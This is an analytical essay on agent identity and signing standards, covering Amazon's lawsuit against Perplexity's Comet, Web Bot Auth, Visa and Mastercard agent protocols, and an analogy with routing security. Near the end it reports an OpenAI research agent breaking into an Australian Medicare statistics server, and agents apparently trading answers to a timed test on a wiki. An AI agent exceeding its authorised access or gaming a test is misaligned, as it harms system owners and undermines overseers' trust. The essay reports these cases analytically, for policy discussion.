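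Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company's chief executive that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Amazon sued a few days later, in November 2025. Its central complaint was that Comet's user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser, did not show when the Assistant was active. If it had, Amazon could have used it to block the Assistant.

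Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* defends part of Perplexity's choice. Websites often disable features for browsers they do not recognise, so new browsers copy the names of established ones. Even Chrome's user-agent string contains names associated with Firefox and Safari. The essay adds that Amazon's interests differ from its customers', since an agent can skip the sponsored products that Amazon is paid to display. It argues that a browser should serve its user even when the site would prefer otherwise.

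Compatibility explains why Comet would use Chrome's name, but not why it had to conceal the Assistant. The ChatGPT agent request that Willison inspected also used Chrome's name, yet its signature identified OpenAI. Amazon had already said it would refuse Perplexity's agent, which gave Perplexity a stronger reason not to identify it.

Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, according to the law firm Jones Day's commentary *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken federal and California computer crime laws by continuing after Amazon told it to stop. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered the case.

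On 4 August the court threw out the injunction. The laws apply to a person who "accesses" a computer without permission. Writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) reasoned that this person was the customer, because the Assistant was a tool and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. He found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, partly because its own security expert had not tied any of the risks specifically to Amazon's site.

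Smith limited the decision to the meaning of "access" on the facts before the court, so it does not give agents a general right to stay anonymous. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity.

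The court's reasoning may also favour the kind of agent least likely to sign its requests. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, stresses that the ruling concerns agents running on a shopper's own machine. An agent in a company's cloud browser sends requests from that company's servers, so its operator could find it harder to argue that only the customer accessed the site. The court did not decide that question.

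Amazon then turned to contract law and blocking. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon alleged Muse browsed without identifying itself and apparently stored customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords, which it keeps in secure storage. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) places the block in a wider struggle over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying.

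Amazon wanted more than transparency. It had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, and its spokesperson said that agents should operate openly and respect a company's decision not to take part. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, the two companies whose signing is best documented. Their signatures would make the block easier to apply.

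Amazon has legitimate reasons to want agents identified. It handles fraud and complaints when a purchase goes wrong, and its staff spent many hours building tools to detect Comet. But it also sells advertising and has its own shopping agents, which gives it a commercial reason to exclude competitors. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that Amazon was talking to possible agent partners. Identification would let Amazon admit those partners and keep others out.

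Amazon's cloud business has different interests, because it sells both a browser service whose agents can sign their requests and a firewall that checks signatures for websites. Content delivery companies benefit similarly, because the more that sites want to tell agents apart, the more they will pay for tools to do it. Cloudflare, for example, publishes software for signing and checking requests and maintains a directory of verified bots.

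### Card networks

Payment companies can offer merchants evidence about who should pay when a purchase goes wrong, which a general-purpose signature does not provide. If a cardholder denies making an online purchase, the merchant usually bears the loss, but it usually moves to the bank that issued the card if the purchase passed an approved identity check. An agent complicates this because the cardholder may have authorised the agent but not the particular purchase.

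Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which it introduced with Cloudflare in October 2025, builds on Web Bot Auth. In the train-ticket example, it would work roughly as follows:

1. TripCo applies to Visa, which approves its agent and publishes the agent's public key.
2. The agent signs its request to the railway and marks it as either browsing or paying.
3. The railway, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, checks the signature against Visa's directory and rejects old or repeated requests.
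4. The agent can also pass on information that helps the railway recognise Alice and take the payment.

The railway does not need to know TripCo because it relies on Visa's approval. Merchants already have contracts and equipment for accepting Visa cards, so they have less to arrange than they would with an unfamiliar credential issuer.

Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, builds more of the control into the payment itself. Mastercard registers agents and replaces the card number with a token for use by a particular agent, within limits the customer has agreed to, so a stolen token is less useful than a stolen card number. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) focuses on proving the customer's consent with signed mandates, which are useful in a dispute even if the merchant never checked who operated the agent.

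All three could speed up adoption if the card networks linked them to liability, as they did with chip cards. In October 2015 the networks made US merchants that could not read chips responsible for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave those merchants a financial reason to replace their terminals. A similar rule for agents might let a merchant that had checked a signature and a mandate pass the loss to the card issuer. Visa's protocol defines the messages needed for such a check but does not change who pays.

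Even a strong rule of this kind would cover only purchases. A payment dispute process does not protect a news site that wants to know who is reading its articles through an agent, or a hospital exchanging records with an insurer.

### Standards bodies and governments

The IETF's work on Web Bot Auth has moved more slowly than its use. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) was an individual proposal from a Cloudflare engineer, revised in May 2025 and intended only as an informational document. The IETF set up a working group that October, and according to *web-bot-auth*, the group was due to submit its specifications for approval by 30 April 2026. It missed that date, and the first version of the current working-group draft, now intended as a formal standard, did not appear until 1 September, when OpenAI had already been signing for at least a year.

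Operators that signed early may have to change their software. The draft has already replaced the older format of the Signature-Agent line and keeps an example of it only to help developers migrate. Google tells sites that the protocol may change again.

NIST, the US standards agency, has begun work on agent identity without imposing requirements. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how companies could apply existing identity and authorisation standards to AI agents, and took comments until 2 April. The paper focuses on agents inside organisations, which is the easier case. The same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security and identity. It planned listening sessions with industry from April.

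The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, announced its own work on agents that April. Google contributed AP2 and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a format for recording what a customer authorised. Having competing payment companies in one group makes a common format for consent more likely, but the alliance still has to turn the two contributions into a standard that merchants and banks will accept.

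Existing laws mostly address a different problem, which is whether people know they are dealing with a machine:

- **European Union:** the AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. It does not require an agent to sign its requests to a website's server.
- **China:** rules in force since September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content, which do not establish who operates an agent.
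- **Singapore:** the government published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, but companies follow it voluntarily.
- **California:** a law in force since 2019 prohibits using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An agent that buys from an automated shop may not be communicating with a person at all.

None of these measures would have settled the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Operators that sign are therefore responding mainly to websites and commercial partners, not to a legal requirement.

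### Are the standards converging?

Designs for signing web requests are converging. OpenAI, Google, Amazon's cloud business and Visa all use the IETF's general standard for HTTP signatures with Web Bot Auth or an extension of it. A merchant that can check one of these signatures can reuse much of its software to check the others.

There is less agreement about whom to trust. Meunier and Major's draft gives websites no way to share opinions about an agent. Cloudflare's directory, HUMAN Security's ratings and Visa's list of approved agents each fill part of that gap. So an operator could sign every request in the same format and still have to apply to several companies before websites accept its agent.

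How to record consent remains the least settled part. AP2's mandates, Mastercard's tokens and the competing delegation drafts at the IETF record different things, and a merchant may need more than one of them. The work at FIDO could bring the payment formats together, but it would not necessarily produce a format for an agent that books a medical appointment or negotiates with a supplier, where there is no card network between the two sides.

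## Where does the comparison between routing and agents hold, and where does it fail?

Designers of agent identity have mostly borrowed from systems other than routing. Chan, Kolt and colleagues took Let's Encrypt as a model for issuing IDs, and the Agent Name Service copies the domain name system. Routing resembles the agent problem in a different way, because independent organizations with no common authority have to decide whether to believe each other's claims. For years, most of the claims in routing were unsigned.

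| In routing | For agents | Is the incentive the same? |
|---|---|---|
| A ROA | An operator's published key | Partly. Both help honest signers, but only a ROA exposes impostors |
| Origin validation | A website's signature check | No. The website keeps more of the benefit |
| A "not found" route | An unsigned agent | Partly. Refusal costs a website less, but an unsigned agent can pass for a person |
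| An AS path | A delegation chain | Partly. One gap breaks either, but a seller can afford to refuse an incomplete chain |

Validators fetch ROAs separately from the routes they check, so a hijacker who uses a false origin cannot avoid the check by omitting information. But an impostor who claims to be Google-Agent can omit the signature. Google leaves some of its genuine requests unsigned, so a website that doesn't also check IP addresses cannot distinguish them from the impostor's. Web Bot Auth therefore has equivalents of "valid" and "not found", but no reliable equivalent of "invalid". An operator could create one by publicly promising to sign every request, much as a domain can with a strict DMARC policy. Until it does, its key helps websites recognise its agents but doesn't stop others from using its name.

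Websites have a better reason to check agents' signatures than networks had to check routes. A shop that checks an agent's signature mainly protects itself, whereas much of the benefit of a network's check goes to others. Mistakes also do less harm to the shop, because it can slow an agent down or ask for another login, while a router usually has to either use a route or drop it.

Networks accept unsigned routes because their customers need to reach every destination. A shop doesn't need to accept every agent, since people can still buy from it directly, but it has trouble identifying the agents it wants to refuse. Suppose 950 people and 50 agents visit a shop unsigned, and its detector flags 90% of the agents and 2% of the people. The shop would block 45 agents and 19 people, so about 30% of the visitors it turned away would be human customers. A router doesn't have this problem, because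 an unsigned route can't be mistaken for anything else.

The nested grants in the train-ticket example work much like BGPsec. Each signer names the next party, and one party that can't sign breaks the chain. An agent that passes on more authority than it received is the counterpart of a route leak. But a network that receives an unsigned path will normally use it anyway because it needs the route, whereas the railway can refuse SeatCo's agent and lose only one sale. That gives SeatCo and TripCo a reason to complete the chain. ASPA is harder to copy because networks change providers rarely enough to publish a list of them, while an agent may pick a new supplier mid-task.

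### What could speed adoption up

An agent operator that signs can gain immediate access to websites that block unknown bots but admit agents they recognise. The first address holders to sign ROAs got no such benefit, because hardly any network was checking them in 2011. But signing helps only if the website welcomes the agent, and Amazon does not welcome many shopping agents. Address holders seldom faced this problem, because knowing who may announce an address block rarely gives another network a reason to refuse it.

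Content delivery companies resemble the large carriers in routing because they can check signatures for millions of websites. They have less influence, though, because a carrier's filter automatically protects every customer behind it, while each website still chooses how to treat unsigned agents. Default settings could matter a great deal, since many site owners will never change them. Payment firms would have more direct leverage if they made liability for a loss depend on the signature check.

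Domain names remove another source of delay. An operator with a website can publish a key without joining a new registry, which avoids anything like ARIN's indemnity or the argument over legacy addresses. But a domain name proves less than an address block. Address blocks are scarce, and the registries know who they allocated each one to. Anyone can register another domain cheaply, so a ban on one domain may not keep a dishonest operator out for long.

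### What could slow it down

Agents are far more numerous than networks and don't last as long. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in company systems, where they outnumbered human identities by 144 to 1. The BGP table had about 84,000 AS numbers in 2025. Operators can copy an agent and run many instances at once, and by default an instance may retain nothing between sessions.

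Signing in the operator's name avoids most of this difficulty, because the number of keys then depends on the number of operators. But a website can't use that signature to tell one instance from another. If a prompt injection takes over one of TripCo's 10,000 agents, the website has to find another way to identify it or block them all. Many companies couldn't identify that agent internally either. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for software.

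A deeper problem is that no registry records who may act for whom, whereas origin validation could rely on the registries' records of who held which addresses. Alice's consent may exist only in her chat with TripCo's agent, so somebody has to record it when she gives it. Her bank could do this for a purchase, and her employer for a business trip, but in many other cases there is no obvious party to do it. Path security had a similar gap.

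Even a complete record would be harder to apply than a ROA. Any router can determine that 10.20.5.0/24 lies inside 10.20.0.0/16 by comparing bits, and all routers will get the same answer. Whether a $190 non-refundable ticket with two changes counts as "a reasonable ticket to Lyon" depends on what Alice meant. Otsuka and colleagues list verifying intent among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes. Errors are also harder to find. A faulty ROA conflicts with a visible route, so outsiders can notice it, but a grant that is too broad looks normal until an agent uses the extra permission.

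Routing also had few honest participants who wanted to avoid recognition, because address holders want other networks to accept their routes under their own AS numbers. An operator whose agents are unwelcome, as Perplexity's were at Amazon, has a reason to hide them. Better checks would not change that motive. The appeals court's ruling in August also made concealment legally safer, at least under computer crime law, for agents that run on a shopper's own computer.

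Competing standards are a less serious difference, because S-BGP and soBGP also competed. But neither was widely deployed, so operators could ignore both. Otsuka and colleagues found that vendors already sell agent credentials that use incompatible formats, rely on different roots of trust and define delegation differently. A merchant that accepts both Visa and Mastercard may have to support two credential schemes.

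These obstacles are most severe for a stranger's agent that claims to act on a particular person's authority, and least severe for a well-known company that signs requests in its own name.

### Would AI-written software shorten the wait?

AI can now write much of the code that creates and checks signatures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents work especially well in software engineering because programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. Both are true of signature checks. SeatGeek's engineers debugged their check by comparing it with a working one, and an agent could do the same many times an hour.

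But missing code caused only a small part of the delay in routing. Indonesian holders hardly used their signing portal until the registry contacted them, Zayo hesitated for about two years to drop paying customers' routes, and North American engineers waited for lawyers to review ARIN's contracts. Reid and colleagues list law among the fields where agents struggle most, because only a qualified practitioner can verify the answer.

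AI could still help with some of the other work. Many holders struggled to find out which parts of old address blocks their customers announced, and an agent could compare the holders' records with the routing table. It could also write individual messages like those that seem to have worked in Indonesia. But someone with authority still has to accept the contract, and the organization bears the consequences if a record is wrong.

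Cheap software can also make identification harder. More people can run their own agents, and operators that want to avoid detection can revise their agents as fast as websites revise their defences. Companies can invent new credential formats faster than a standards body can choose between them.

### Who should decide which agents get in?

If a few content delivery companies check most agent traffic, their lists of trusted agents could determine who can use much of the web. Cooper and colleagues had a similar concern about the registries' power over routes. Meunier and Major's design partly addresses this concern, because an operator keeps its key on its own domain and any website can check the signature without Cloudflare's permission. Websites would still depend on the companies' lists. They could replace those lists without changing the signature format, but small websites probably won't,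 because they hire a delivery company to avoid such work.

The large carriers are a poor guide to how these gatekeepers would behave. A carrier that drops invalid routes applies a mechanical rule to statements that the address holders signed themselves, so it has little room to favour anyone. Compiling a list of trusted agents requires judging their reputations, and some of the companies doing this, such as Amazon, have commercial interests in the outcome.

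Small developers could lose the most. Otsuka and colleagues list the risk of a "two-tiered web" as a limitation of the OpenID Foundation's proposals, in which recognised companies' agents would pass easily while everyone else's met blocks and extra tests. Chan, Kolt and colleagues, who favour agent IDs, could respond that their ID service would be free and that they would require IDs only for risky actions. But a free ID would not give a newcomer a reputation, so a list limited to familiar operators would still exclude them.

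The third objection concerns anonymous access, which the Educated Guesswork essay partly defended against Amazon's demand for openness. Signatures need not end anonymity for most people. A Web Bot Auth signature identifies TripCo, which operates the agent, but not Alice, who is one of its many customers. Someone who runs an agent at home is less anonymous, because the operator and the principal are the same person, and every website that receives the signature can recognise that person again. South's warning about records that track people across services applies most to these users.

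The proposal to require more proof of identity where an agent could do more harm meets these objections better than a universal rule would. A news site could limit how fast unsigned agents read its pages without identifying anyone, while a payment firm could demand full proof of identity before it moves money. The proposal does not help a developer who is unknown to every gatekeeper and whose agent needs to make large payments.

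### What one organization can do alone

The framework by Reid and colleagues, dated 10 August 2026, addresses how far a single organization's control extends. It sorts deployments by the minimum set of rules that all the interacting agents share. Australia's industry department commissioned the framework from Gradient Institute, a research organization, and released it as the first publication of the country's AI Safety Institute, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

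| Setting | Example | What one organization controls | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's internal system for processing claims | Every agent and the system as a whole | Nothing further to govern the agents |
| Federated governance | A marketplace that several companies share | Its own agents | Agreed rules and a way to enforce them |
| Open environment | Agents that meet on the open internet | Its own agents, and whether to deploy them at all | Public infrastructure and collective action |

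In the shared marketplace, new failures arise because the participants' incentives conflict. On the open internet, failures can spread through whole populations of agents, and there is no central authority to stop them. Reid and colleagues say the controls they recommend depend on missing infrastructure, including identity standards. They also describe gaps that neither single organizations nor voluntary coalitions can close, but leave the response to policymakers.

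Internet routing also fits their description of an open environment. A carrier can filter its customers' routes without anyone's help, and a company can restrict its agents' tools or require a person to approve certain actions. But the company cannot make a stranger's agent carry a credential, just as a carrier cannot make a distant address holder sign a ROA. The difference is that a company's precautions protect outsiders from its agents, even outsiders who check nothing.

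### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a public website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had already failed to get non-public data from another government health body. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

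Some security researchers doubted that the agent needed to hack anything. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the website's code directed visitors to an entry point that required no login, and that neither side had released the agent's logs. The tabled documents show that Services Australia's security staff confirmed a vulnerability on 15 September. Both findings can be true, because a page open to everyone may still accept commands it should block.

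The government learned of the breach nearly three months after it happened. A signature on the agent's requests could have shortened only the first part of that delay.

| Delay | Length | Could a signature have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | Yes, if Services Australia had noticed the requests |
| From the internal record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | No |
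| From the email to its first reading | About 36 hours | No |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | No |

OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs, and then wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. If the agent had signed its requests and Services Australia had logged the signatures, the agency's staff could have traced the requests to OpenAI in June.

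Without signatures, outsiders must rely on much weaker clues. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a separate case in which thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used a wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, had his own AI agent search other websites for the odd names those agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. A group he belongs to has found likely activity by the agents on at least 14 websites. Signatures could prove whose agents they were, but only if the operator signs for its internal agents as well as its products. OpenAI's public instructions for recognising its signatures concern a product.

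Proof of identity would probably not have prevented the breach. The website was open to anonymous visitors, so an unsigned agent would still have got in, and a valid OpenAI signature might have made the requests look more trustworthy. A record of delegation wouldn't have revealed a problem either, because the task, research into medical spending, was legitimate and the fault lay in how the agent pursued it. Martin cites an analysis by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, that linked attack techniques used against other websites during ordinary searches for data to agents previously attributed to OpenAI.

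A narrower grant of authority, such as permission only to read published reports, could have helped if software outside the agent had enforced it. The vulnerable server could not have enforced it, but OpenAI could have by restricting what the agent could send, and it needed no shared standard to do so. The Orange España outage, in which every signature was genuine, showed the same limit in routing.

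Australia's response deals mainly with conduct and disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists several of the 18 recommendations the government accepted on 10 November. They include considering a duty to report AI safety incidents within a set time, exploring legal protection for companies that disclose them, and considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The government also plans an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026) and intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

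A reporting deadline would address the delay of weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email, a delay that signatures could not have shortened. But an operator can report only what it has noticed, and it may be tempted to leave something out. If requests were signed, a regulator could check the operator's report against the victims' logs.
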